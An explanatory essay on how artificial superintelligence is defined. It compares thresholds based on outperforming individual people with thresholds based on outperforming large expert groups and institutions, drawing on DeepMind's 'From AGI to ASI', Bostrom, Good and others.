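# Defining superintelligence by comparison with human institutions

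## What the definition claims

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Most definitions compare a machine with the most capable individual people, but a newer kind compares it with large organised groups, such as research fields and corporations. Under these newer definitions, a machine is superintelligent when it can know and solve more than such groups can.

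A machine could outperform every living mathematician individually, each on problems from that person's own specialty, and still fall short of mathematics as an organised field. The field has thousands of specialists who split up problems, check each other's proofs, train their successors and add to a literature that none of them has read in full. Together they can finish in ten years work that would take any one of them several lifetimes.

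AI systems already do research-level work on particular problems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, lists several results from 2026. One is a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. Another is a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many of them written out for the proof-checking program Lean. These results show strength on chosen problems, but they don't settle whether a system outperforms the whole field, because researchers in the field also decide which problems deserve the effort.

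Under this definition, AI becomes superintelligent when human institutions are no longer the cognitive reference point. An institution here is a lasting organisation or system of rules through which many people think and act together. Laboratories, courts and firms are institutions, and so are scientific fields, even though they have no headquarters or payroll. The cognitive reference point is the performer whose best work is the standard for judging other answers.

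Psychologists use "reference point" in a related way. Holyoak and Gordon (1983) describe how people rate a less typical shade of a colour as more similar to a typical shade than the typical shade is to the less typical one. The more familiar item is the reference point against which people judge the other. That finding concerns colours, countries and university campuses, so it offers only an analogy here, though a useful one. At present, a machine's proof counts as correct when it passes checks by mathematicians or by methods they trust. If the machine became the reference point, people would judge a mathematician's proof by whether it matched the machine's result.

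### A capability or a state of the world

The one-sentence claim can be read in two ways, and either reading can hold without the other. On the capability reading, superintelligence is a system's ability to outperform human institutions, whether or not anyone lets it do so. On the regime reading, superintelligence is a lasting state of affairs between AI and society, in which scientists, judges and managers take the machine's answers as the standard and measure their own against it.

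*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes a thought experiment in which the capability exists without the regime. An artificial system far more capable than any human or human institution, across a broad range of matters that bear on government, holds a defined role under a constitution. National, regional and local bodies keep full authority over everything they have not expressly delegated upward, and human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role. A parliament can therefore reject the system's plan, and that decision stands. The example is imperfect, because a parliament might keep the power to overrule a plan after losing the ability to tell whether the plan was good.

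The regime could exist without the capability. Suppose the editors of scientific journals stop recruiting referees and accept whatever a cheap AI reviewer passes. A good panel of specialists would still catch more errors, but editors no longer use one, and authors learn to write for the AI reviewer. Human institutions would then have stopped setting the standard in science, even though no superhuman system exists.

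Falling prices could push the world in that direction. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", in which at least the mental work that today's AI can do becomes a cheap commodity, even if the best systems stop improving. The forecast extends current trends by a decade and covers only prices, so editors and judges could still decline the cheap option. But this route to the regime doesn't require a machine that outperforms a research field.

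The two readings also call for different evidence. Establishing the capability requires testing the system against strong human groups, while establishing the regime requires observing what people do, for instance whether they follow a court or a machine when the two give different answers. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper on whether machines could become persons in law, shows why it helps to keep the two readings separate. It defines superintelligence by what the system can do and leaves open whether human law could constrain such a system, or even survive its arrival. If it had defined superintelligence as a world in which institutions no longer set the standard, that definition would have answered much of the question.

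### From general intelligence to superintelligence

Discussions of superintelligence usually start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI roughly as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at the level of the median human and artificial superintelligence (ASI) above the level of large groups of experts. Both terms require breadth. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are not ASIs because each is superhuman in only one domain.

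A wide gap separates the median person from a large group of experts. Current systems already exceed people in many respects, so on this account the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start. It will have gained competence at the tasks where earlier systems were weak. A system that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a superintelligence of some sort, but not ASI as the DeepMind report uses the term.

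The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, quoted in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Good predicted that a sufficiently good machine would start designing a better one, after which "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines". This is an early form of the regime reading because it describes who will do the work. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) fits the capability reading. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

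Good's argument has a gap that matters for whether superintelligence should be defined by comparison with individuals or institutions. Teams design computers, drawing on a whole industry, so a machine could surpass any one engineer without surpassing the industry that built it.

Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, measured machines against a community as well as an individual. His later milestones were a machine with a general problem-solving capacity near that of one human in the fields it was designed for, then one near the capacity of the computer science community, and then one with many times that capacity. He expected the step from one human to the community to take little more than ten years, because engineers could build ten thousand copies of the first machine. In an afterthought, he suggested that he had overestimated the size of machine needed,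 because scientists cooperate through speech, which carries limited information, while the parts of one large machine would have rapid access to each other in full detail.

The community mattered to Solomonoff because he thought its size set the speed of progress. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community as 1, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Solomonoff assumed that x grows at a rate proportional to c:

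d(ln x)/dt = Ac

With c held at 1, computing power per dollar doubled every four years in his model, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Steady spending at a rate R adds machine researchers to the community:

dc/dt = Rx

Starting from c = 1 and x = 1, the two equations combine into

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The squared term makes growth accelerate as the community grows, and for any positive R the community reaches infinite size in a finite time. If the yearly budget would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price (R = 0.1), that time is about 11 years. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail near that point, but he thought a hundredfold increase in those years very likely. The model depends heavily on its first assumption, that twice as many researchers make computing improve twice as fast. Still, it gives a reason to measure a machine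 against a community, because on these assumptions the pace of improvement doubles when machine researchers match the human ones in number and skill.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word "superintelligence" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but his main claim was that its creation would take humanity into "a regime as radically different from our human past" as humans are from the lower animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), compared the machine itself with the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the word widely known and kept the comparison with individual people for the basic definition, but it also described higher levels. In its growth curve, which the online reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises, machine intelligence passes the human level, then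 the level at which one system is as capable as all of human civilisation, and then reaches "strong superintelligence". The literature therefore already included a threshold above whole societies by 2014, but the word "superintelligence" on its own referred to a lower one.

### What a definition has to fix

The phrase "smarter than humans" is too vague to define superintelligence. A usable definition must first specify a comparison class, meaning the people or groups against whom the machine is measured. An individual threshold requires AI to outperform every single person, while a collective threshold requires it to outperform large, well-coordinated groups of experts. The comparison group could also be as small as one laboratory or as large as the whole of humanity. A definition based on groups must also specify whether to assess them as they are, with their rivalries and duplicated work,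 or as they would be if they cooperated well.

The range of tasks needs equal care, because small changes in wording affect which machines qualify. *From Slaves to Synths?* at one point describes machines that exceed humans "across every domain" and shortly afterwards an intellect that does so in "almost all meaningful fields". A machine that fell short of humans in a single specialty would fail the first wording but could still meet the second. Bostrom's 1998 definition included general wisdom and social skills as well as scientific creativity, so a machine that did brilliant science but negotiated badly would not have met it. A definition that compares machines with institutions has to cover what institutions do, such as settling disputes or running a vaccination programme over several years.

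A single number cannot capture how far ahead "far exceeds" has to be, because a performer can be better in more than one way. *Superintelligence 5*, another part of the same reading guide, compares this with baking, where a better baker may bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. Vinge thought the difference between faster and better thinking was profound. He called a human-like mind running at very high speed only "weak superhumanity", and he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to a human insight. The distinction matters more when the comparison is with an institution, because a firm can compete with a machine that merely produces more by hiring more people, but hiring helps much less against a machine that has ideas none of the new staff would have had.

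A definition also has to fix a deadline and a level of technology for the human side. A chemist with a library and a computer can do more than the same chemist with pencil and paper, so the threshold for superintelligence rises as technology improves. Genewein and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which people with no deadline and no limit on tools could first build an ASI and then have it solve the task, so no machine could ever count as better than humans. The definition needs rules for the machine's side too, above all on copying. Software is easy to copy, and a single ASI might consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If the rules allow this, a machine that narrowly beats each mathematician may be much closer to outperforming the whole field of mathematics than the opening contrast suggests, provided that the copies can divide the work and combine their results.

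Finally, a definition has to make clear what it leaves out. Bostrom's explicitly left open what the superintelligence is made of and whether it is conscious. Definitions usually leave out goals too. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If he is right, no one can tell from a machine's ability alone, however great, whether the machine is good. In 1965, Good had already separated ability from safety when he called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

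## Definitions that compare AI with individual people

Many definitions of superintelligence resemble the one in Bostrom's 2014 book, which defines a superintelligence as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, the opening part of the online guide to the book).

"Greatly exceeds" does not specify a margin, or whether a lead in speed counts for as much as a lead in accuracy. "Humans" could mean typical adults, leading specialists or everyone who has ever lived. A second wording from the book is more precise about which humans are meant. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, the computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes it as "the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. "Best" specifies which people to compare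 with, and "current" keeps the standard from rising as later generations become better educated. But this wording also requires less breadth, since "many" domains are fewer than virtually all.

Comparing a machine with the best human minds can mean two things. One is to compare it with each person across the whole range of tasks. A machine could pass this test on breadth alone, because a brilliant chemist is rarely also a good tax lawyer and a good poet. The other is to compare it with the best person in each field, so with the best chemist in chemistry and the best poet in poetry. Most definitions seem to use this second, harder test. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* points out that even matching experts in every field is beyond any one human, and that only a large collection of top experts would have such ability between them. A threshold based on individuals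 therefore already includes the breadth of a large group, though not what its members achieve by working together.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human" is too ill-defined to serve as a comparison class. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way to add up abilities. This is a serious problem for "human-level" AI, where the answer depends on which human is meant. It matters less for superintelligence, because a machine far above the best performers is above everyone else too. The choice of tasks is still a problem. The phrase "domains of interest" sensibly excludes trivia such as memorising telephone directories, but it doesn't specify whose interest counts, or how many people have to care about a skill before a machine's failure at it matters.

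### Faster minds and better minds

Bostrom also describes forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, however long they have. (He adds a collective form, made up of many smaller minds.)

His simplest example of speed is an emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain, running on fast hardware. According to *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post that reproduces the passage, an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. That figure is about right, since eight hours multiplied by a million is roughly 900 years of continuous thought. The outside world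 would seem very slow to such a mind. A teacup dropped from one metre takes about 0.45 seconds to land, which would feel like an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed.

Wilks doubts that speed has much to do with intelligence. Calculators have been very fast for decades without anyone calling them intelligent, and he suspects that a superfast teacher or diplomat would not be a great success. A fast mind also would not speed up the hands that turn the pages of a directory. The calculator is a weak counterexample, because Bostrom's speed form of superintelligence starts from a whole human mind, and a calculator has almost none of a human mind's abilities. The teacher and the diplomat are better counterexamples, because their work depends on how quickly other people can respond, and a definition that covers virtually all domains has to include teaching and diplomacy.

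Speed also makes the definition easier to satisfy than it first appears. *Misnaming and other issues with OpenAI's human level* discusses a level on a scale from the AI company OpenAI, at which a system solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Such systems already run far faster than people, so the essay says they would arguably count as speed superintelligences. To exclude them, "greatly exceeds" would have to mean more than doing ordinary work faster.

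The quality form, which is close to Vinge's idea of thinking that is better and not just faster, is harder to measure. *Superintelligence 5* compares it to the difference between people with and without a particular mental ability. *Quality superintelligence*, a short reference entry by Pablo and Leo, adds that the system must be at least as fast as a typical human mind, which excludes a machine that has profound insights but thinks far more slowly than people do.

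Bostrom thinks the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually achieve, because each could develop the technology needed to build the others. Wilks finds this odd, arguing that the quality of AI has improved through better theories, better algorithms and greater capacity, never through faster processing alone. More recent systems weaken that argument because they can use extra computation to reason before they answer. Genewein and colleagues list more computation for such reasoning among the developments that could enable new capabilities. However, the extra reasoning helps only where a system can tell its good ideas from its bad ones.

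### How far ahead is far enough

The best-known attempt to turn these words into a scale is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which rates systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms all humans. The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. "Levels of AGI" defines an artificial superintelligence as a system that is superhuman at a wide range of non-physical tasks.

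The paper rates AlphaFold as superhuman within its narrow domain because it predicts protein structures better than the world's top scientists. It places AlphaGo one level lower. The top level also includes skills that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, so a system with any ability at these would outperform everyone.

Percentiles cannot show how far a machine is ahead of the best human. A chess program that barely beats the world champion and one that never loses a game both outperform 100% of humans. Morris and colleagues therefore dropped the word "greatly" from Bostrom's definition. This gives their scale a clear threshold for superintelligence, but a tiny improvement could turn a system at the top of the "Exceptional" level into a superintelligence.

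The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 call for a prohibition, again includes a margin over human performance, describing systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The phrase describes what leading AI companies aim to build and appears in the statement's context paragraph, not in its demand. A signatory writing in Asia Times nevertheless uses it as the definition of superintelligence. "All humans" is clearer than Bostrom's "humans", but "significantly" is no more exact than his "greatly".

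In statistics, "significant" does have an exact meaning, but it is the wrong one for this purpose. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), which compares a machine with teams of experts, divides the machine's average lead on a family of tasks by the standard error of that lead:

m = average lead / (s / √n)

Here s measures how much the machine's lead varies from task to task, and n is the number of tasks. The machine passes if m reaches a chosen value, such as 2. Suppose it leads by one point on average and s is 10. With 100 tasks, m is 1 and the machine fails, but with 10,000 tasks, m is 10 and it passes. The formula measures how sure the testers can be that the machine is ahead at all, and a longer test makes them surer without making the lead any larger.

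The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, measures the size of the lead instead. On its definition, the gap between the machine and the best human must be twice the gap between the best human and the typical professional, on virtually all cognitive tasks. If T is the typical professional's score and B is the best human's, the machine needs

B + 2(B − T)

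This comparison is appealing because people have some idea of how much better a top surgeon or programmer is than an ordinary one. But the result depends on the unit of measurement. For example, a typical programmer might take 12 hours to finish a job that the best programmer finishes in 4 (both figures are invented).

| How the testers measure speed | Typical | Best | Machine needs | Time per job |
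|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per job | 12 | 4 | −12 | Impossible |
| Jobs finished in 12 hours | 1 | 3 | 7 | About 1 hour 43 minutes |
| Speed as a multiple of the typical programmer's, with gaps as ratios | 1 | 3 | 27 | About 27 minutes |

In the last row, "twice the gap" means applying the best programmer's threefold advantage twice more, so the machine is nine times as fast as the best programmer. All three rows describe the same two people. A definition of this kind needs a rule about units for every task it covers, but nobody has a natural unit for tasks such as writing a good novel.

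Limits on possible performance also cause trouble. If the typical translator scores 80 out of 100 on some test and the best scores 95, the machine would need an impossible 125. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares avoid this problem in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by defining a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem, at least where there is room to improve substantially on human performance. The machine therefore doesn't have to outperform humans at noughts and crosses, which a careful child can play perfectly.

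*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines prediction as anticipating what will happen and steering as bringing about a chosen outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's companion website, explains why only prediction has an objective score. Suppose an event happens eight times in ten, and a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred. An honest forecast of 80% scores 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a forecast of 100% scores 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the honest forecast has the highest average score. Testers can use such a rule to rank a machine against any human forecaster on the same questions. Steering has no equivalent rule, because two equally skilled generals can be trying to bring about opposite results. To grade a machine's steering,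 testers must first know or decide what outcome it is supposed to bring about.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition merges understanding with acting, so that every intelligent system is an agent by definition. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps predicts journey times without driving the car. Yudkowsky and Soares partly answer this by arguing that very good prediction requires planning, for instance to design an experiment and change it when the magnets turn out to be too weak. But the wording of the definition still matters, because a system that answered every scientific question and never pursued a goal of its own could come close to meeting Bostrom's definition while falling well short of theirs.

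### Strong at most things, weak at a few

All of these definitions allow some exceptions, which matter because current AI has uneven, or "jagged", abilities. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) traces the term "jagged" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that outperform the smartest humans in some of the hardest intellectual competitions but are "still spikey", with serious weaknesses.

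Average scores can hide uneven performance. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a system may answer one question correctly and then give a confident, wrong answer to a similar one. It cites a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57% of the way to human-level general intelligence. It warns that systems can use their strengths to compensate for weaknesses, and that these "capability contortions" create a brittle illusion of generality.

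Uneven competence may come partly from hidden sub-skills. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* studies a network trained on a small artificial task that has two layers. One layer adds up records on a board, and the other uses one of those sums and the history of earlier boards to predict what comes next. While learning to predict, the network learned to compute the sums unevenly, which explained some but not all of its prediction failures. In a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a task needs, so they cannot easily list in advance where the system will fail.

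Morris and colleagues expect "virtually all" to require a very high share of tasks, but probably less than 100%, since individual people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. They decline to name a figure such as 90%. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, requires less breadth of "powerful AI", which he describes in *The Adolescence of Technology* as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across "most relevant fields".

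Any percentage depends on how the list divides up the work. A machine that could do all the mathematics but not negotiate would score 98% on a list with fifty kinds of mathematics and one entry for negotiation. Weighting the tasks by importance helps, but people disagree about importance, and a major skill can depend on a minor one. If a project has twenty steps that must all go right, it succeeds about 82% of the time at 99% reliability per step, but only about 36% of the time at 95%. A machine could be superhuman at nineteen of the steps and still do worse than an ordinary team because it keeps failing at the twentieth, which might be noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing.

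The most workable way to read "virtually all" is therefore to judge each weakness by what it prevents the system from doing. A superintelligence could be poor at judging perfume with little effect on its other work. But being poor at spotting its own errors or learning new skills would damage its work in almost every domain, so a definition that excused such a weakness as one exception in a hundred would be too lenient.

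### Beating people one at a time

The main objection to individual thresholds, which also applied to Good's argument, is that people do their most demanding work in teams. Bostrom acknowledged in 1998 that companies and the scientific community can perform tasks that no individual can. In a note in the same paper, he mentioned that producing a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. If a machine did each engineer's job slightly better than that engineer does, one copy working at human speed would still need about 400 years to do what the team does in one, and the comparison doesn't show that it could keep the parts of the design consistent.

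Defenders of the individual threshold reply that such a machine wouldn't stay a single copy at human speed for long. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) sets the bare minimum for superintelligence at a large number of AIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating extremely well. At that speed, four copies work as many hours as all 400 engineers. Genewein and colleagues add that each copy would start with everything the original had learned and could share new lessons directly with similar copies, whereas a human team has to train every new engineer.

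The guide to Bostrom's book goes further and suggests that a fast enough single mind can do anything a comparable group can, because a group must divide its work and spend time communicating. It gives diversity as a counterexample, since members of a group bring different knowledge and approaches, but replies that one fast system could vary its approach over time. This reply is weaker for a machine with uneven abilities, because identical copies have the same blind spots, while one engineer may catch what another misses. Developers could train some copies as specialists, but they would have to know where the weaknesses were.

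Adding workers also doesn't always increase results proportionally. In the discussion below the guide, one reader reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organised. Another, who had worked on graphene, replied that researchers had already done the easy experiments. Neither offered evidence that could decide between the explanations. If poor organisation is to blame, machines that coordinate better could overtake a scientific field with far fewer copies than the field has scientists. If the remaining problems are harder, machines would face them too, and some experiments would take just as long no matter how fast the machines could think.

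The reply is therefore plausible for work that is mostly thinking, such as mathematics or software, and less certain where results depend on laboratories, factories or other people. A definition based on individuals could include management among its tasks and require the machine to outperform the best human manager. But if both managed the same human staff, the comparison wouldn't show whether the machine and its copies could outperform the whole company.

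## Definitions that compare AI with large groups of experts

A company can do work that none of its employees could do alone. Some definitions of superintelligence therefore compare AI with a whole company or something larger. The most detailed is in Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, where Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity.

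One reason for setting the threshold at a large group of experts is to avoid having to decide how to count machines. The same AI can run as one system or as millions of copies, and it is often unclear whether the copies are one performer or many. This matters much less when the human side is already a large group, because one system and a million copies have to outperform the same people.

"Large group" is still vague, so the DeepMind report adds figures. An ASI should at least reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and cultural artefacts (such as textbooks) of 2010. It should also do the same tasks faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". Genewein and colleagues offer these figures to give the idea "a bit more flavor". They think of intelligence as a continuum, modelled on a theoretical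 measure called the Legg-Hutter score, so the exact point where ASI begins is unimportant for their purposes. A law or safety policy that used this definition would need to be more exact.

### What 30,000 experts could do in ten years

Genewein and colleagues describe the group as roughly the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. If it has 30,000 members, then in ten years they put in

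30,000 × 10 = 300,000 expert-years

At 2,000 working hours a year, 300,000 person-years of work is 600 million hours. The machine would have to produce a better result within one year.

In an August 2025 interview, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, guessed that a significant new theorem might take one of the world's top mathematicians a thousand hours to prove (The Singju Post, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next*, 2025). The hypothetical group has 600,000 times as many hours. A machine that proved such a theorem in an afternoon would be remarkable, but that proof alone would be little evidence of how the machine compares with the group.

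The words "single problem" make the standard much harder to meet. In a real field, 30,000 researchers work on thousands of different questions, and only a few dozen people may ever have worked seriously on any one question. A machine that solves a famous open problem may have beaten only those few dozen people, whereas the definition compares it with the whole field working on nothing else for ten years.

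How much the extra people would help depends on the problem. Thousands of chemists can easily divide the work of testing a million chemical compounds. A larger group is also more likely to find a proof that needs one unexpected idea, even though that work can't be divided, because any member might think of the idea. Suppose each expert has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the idea within ten years, independently of the others. Thirty experts would then have about a 0.3% chance of finding it, and 30,000 would have about a 95% chance.

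Human experts in a field tend to succeed or fail on the same problems, because they have read the same papers and learned the same methods. Copies of one AI model are probably even more alike. Genewein and colleagues think human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from the diversity that comes with specialisation. They leave open how much a group of near-identical language models can gain from diversity.

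The size of the group also varies within the DeepMind report. The main text describes tens of thousands of experts working for ten years, but the summary at the end mentions only "thousands" of experts and "years". A reader who took the summary to mean 3,000 experts working for five years would get 15,000 expert-years, a twentieth of the figure above. The difference hardly matters in an informal account, but a regulator would have to choose one version.

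For AI, matching the amount of work done by a large group of experts could be the easy part. If each copy of an AI is as good as one expert and works ten times as fast, 30,000 copies can do 300,000 expert-years of work in a year. Genewein and colleagues cite a rough estimate that the number of copies developers can run might grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a developer who could run 1,000 such copies would reach 30,000 in a little over a year. According to the DeepMind report, it is hard to argue against counting millions of much faster human-level systems as the step from AGI to ASI. But as with people, the same number of hours does not guarantee the same result, and the report leaves open which kinds of problem groups of AIs can solve.

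The factor of ten causes a different difficulty, since a lot of research time goes on waiting. Let w be the share of the ten years that the human group spends waiting for things that thinking cannot hurry, such as cells growing or a factory making a prototype. A machine that thinks infinitely fast but runs the same experiments needs

10w years

The machine can be ten times as fast as the group only if the group spends no more than a tenth of its time waiting for experiments. If the group waits for three of its ten years, the machine can be at most 3.3 times as fast, unless it needs fewer or shorter experiments. It might well need fewer, because a better theory can make some experiments unnecessary. Altman, who expects similar limits, said in the same interview that big progress in science will probably need new instruments and experiments, because "the real world is slow and messy".

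Taken literally, the factor of ten could disqualify a machine at any task that needs a long trial, such as finding out whether a drug taken in middle age prevents dementia. "Virtually all tasks" allows some exceptions, but trials like this are common in medicine, agriculture and education. Applying the factor only to thinking time would be more sensible.

An AI can beat a single person through breadth alone, but not the group of experts in DeepMind's definition, because each task gets a new group, with chemists for chemistry and tax lawyers for tax. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by "cognitive" tasks but ASI by domains of human activity, which would include nursing and bricklaying as well as intellectual work. The rest of their report is about cognitive ability, so they presumably don't require an ASI to do physical work.

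### The best group that people could form

The DeepMind report changes its definition in a footnote. There, a "collective" means the best that a large, well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could hypothetically achieve, "whether that is via the best individual or an optimally-sized group".

The first concerns tasks that large groups do badly. Thirty thousand novelists writing one book together would probably produce something worse than the best of them could write alone. The footnote allows the group to leave the writing to its best novelist. Otherwise, a machine could beat the group at fiction by writing a mediocre novel. If P(n) is the best result that n well-organised people can achieve, the machine has to beat the highest P(n) for any group size up to the limit. That range includes n = 1, so a collective threshold of this kind can never be lower than the individual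 one.

The hypothetical group of thirty thousand experts is an ideal. No real institution has ever had to perform as well, and possibly none could. Thirty thousand people form about 450 million pairs, so most pairs can never talk, and somebody has to decide who needs to know what. Real researchers also repeat each other's failed experiments because nobody published the failures, keep data from rivals, and spend months applying for grants. The hypothetical group is organised well enough to avoid most of this waste.

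If a real field achieved a fifth of what the ideal group would achieve with the same people (again an invented figure), a machine that did twice as well as the real field would reach only 40% of the standard. By DeepMind's definition, this machine would not be an ASI, even if funders and journal editors had excellent reasons to trust it over any panel of specialists and human institutions were no longer the cognitive reference point in practice.

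There is still good reason to use an ideal group. If the standard were what real institutions achieve, a machine could come to count as superintelligent because the institutions got worse. For example, a statistics office that lost half its staff to budget cuts would be easier to outperform, even if the machine had not improved. The standard would also depend on which country's ministry or which company the testers chose.

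The drawback is that nobody has observed such a group. The phrase "could hypothetically achieve" also needs interpretation. In one sense, a group of people could achieve any proof short enough to write down, because somebody might find it by chance. The footnote must mean something closer to what a well-run group would probably achieve. Working that out requires estimating how people would perform under an untried form of organisation, and careful judges could easily disagree widely. Genewein and colleagues accept that benchmarks built on their definition would be completely impractical.

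### The moving target

Genewein and colleagues call human performance a moving target because it rises as people's technology and education improve. If the standard is what people can currently do, a machine could count as superintelligent one year and stop counting a few years later without getting any worse.

In the extreme case, people build an ASI and let it do the task. Suppose they could build one in 30 years. With a 40-year deadline, they could spend 30 years building the ASI and leave it ten to work. They would then do as well as an ASI on any task it can finish in ten years. The same is true of harder tasks with longer deadlines, so the definition has to set a deadline.

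To stop the group of experts from first building an ASI, DeepMind's definition limits them to ten years and the technology of 2010. Genewein and colleagues say that this is not enough to build one, and history supports their claim. The world's AI researchers, backed by the whole chip industry, started from the technology of 2010 and had not built an ASI by 2020.

The definition needs to limit the group to both ten years and the tools of 2010, because otherwise the group might build superintelligence itself. A century might be enough time to do so even with the tools of 2010. If the group had only ten years but could use the tools of 2026, it would start with AI that already does research-level mathematics, and the DeepMind report does not rule out rapid progress from that point.

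The choice of 2010 is still somewhat arbitrary. The DeepMind report gives no reason for preferring it to 2005 or 2015. The year is convenient because it falls just before neural networks with many layers became the leading method in AI, but the idea of superintelligence doesn't require it. The choice also matters more in some fields than in others. Leaving AI aside, mathematicians had much the same tools in 2010 as they have today, but geneticists did not yet have CRISPR gene editing, which scientists first described as a programmable tool in 2012. Relative to current practice, the threshold is therefore lower in genetics than in mathematics.

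The date also gives the machine an advantage, because it has learned from everything people have published since 2010 and the hypothetical experts have not. If the task is to design a treatment for an inherited disease, the machine can draw on CRISPR because human scientists discovered it. Some of its lead over the group would therefore come from what human geneticists have learned since 2010.

The best reason to use a cutoff date is to avoid deciding what counts as AI. A chess program probably does and a spreadsheet doesn't, but a search engine or a package that fits statistical models is harder to classify. Without a date, the rules could give both sides today's library and withhold AI from the people, but they would also have to forbid the people from building a large language model, because that library contains papers on how to do it.

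It is also unclear whether "the technology available in 2010" means the equipment the group starts with or the only equipment it may use during its ten years. The second reading would be strange, because research groups spend much of their time making new instruments and software. On the first reading, a group with a suitable problem might reinvent part of the AI of the 2010s. That would raise the standard somewhat, but the reinvented AI would still fall well short of an ASI.

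A fixed date keeps the standard constant, but real institutions keep changing. By 2040, a laboratory may consist of a few dozen people directing thousands of AI systems. A new machine could outperform 30,000 experts using the tools of 2010 and still do worse than that laboratory. The machine would be an ASI by DeepMind's definition, yet scientists would still go to the laboratory for the best answer. So whether human institutions remain the reference point depends partly on whether an institution still counts as human when AI does most of its work.

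### When people have nothing left to add

Genewein and colleagues also describe an alternative that needs no date and no fixed number of years. Under this "human obsolescence" definition, an AI is an ASI when it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of people. If S(AI) is the machine's general intelligence score when it works alone, and S(AI + people) is the score of the machine and the group together, the condition is

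S(AI + people) − S(AI) ≈ 0

People may use any tools, including the AI itself, so the changing human baseline is no longer a problem. The scores below, for three invented systems, show how this definition differs from one that only requires the AI to outperform the group.

| | People alone | AI alone | AI and people together | AI beats the group | People add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60 | 50 | 75 | No | No |
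| System B | 60 | 80 | 90 | Yes | No |
| System C | 60 | 95 | 95 | Yes | Yes |

System B outperforms the people but makes mistakes they can catch, so the two do better together than either does alone. Only System C meets the obsolescence definition.

This threshold is normally the higher one. A well-run team can ignore a member who has nothing useful to offer, so the machine and the people together should do at least as well as the people alone. If the machine alone does as well as the two together, it must also do at least as well as the people alone. The reverse doesn't hold, as System B shows. Genewein and colleagues think the obsolescence threshold could be quite a bit higher than their own if people can use AI to extend their abilities far into the range where the AI is already superintelligent.

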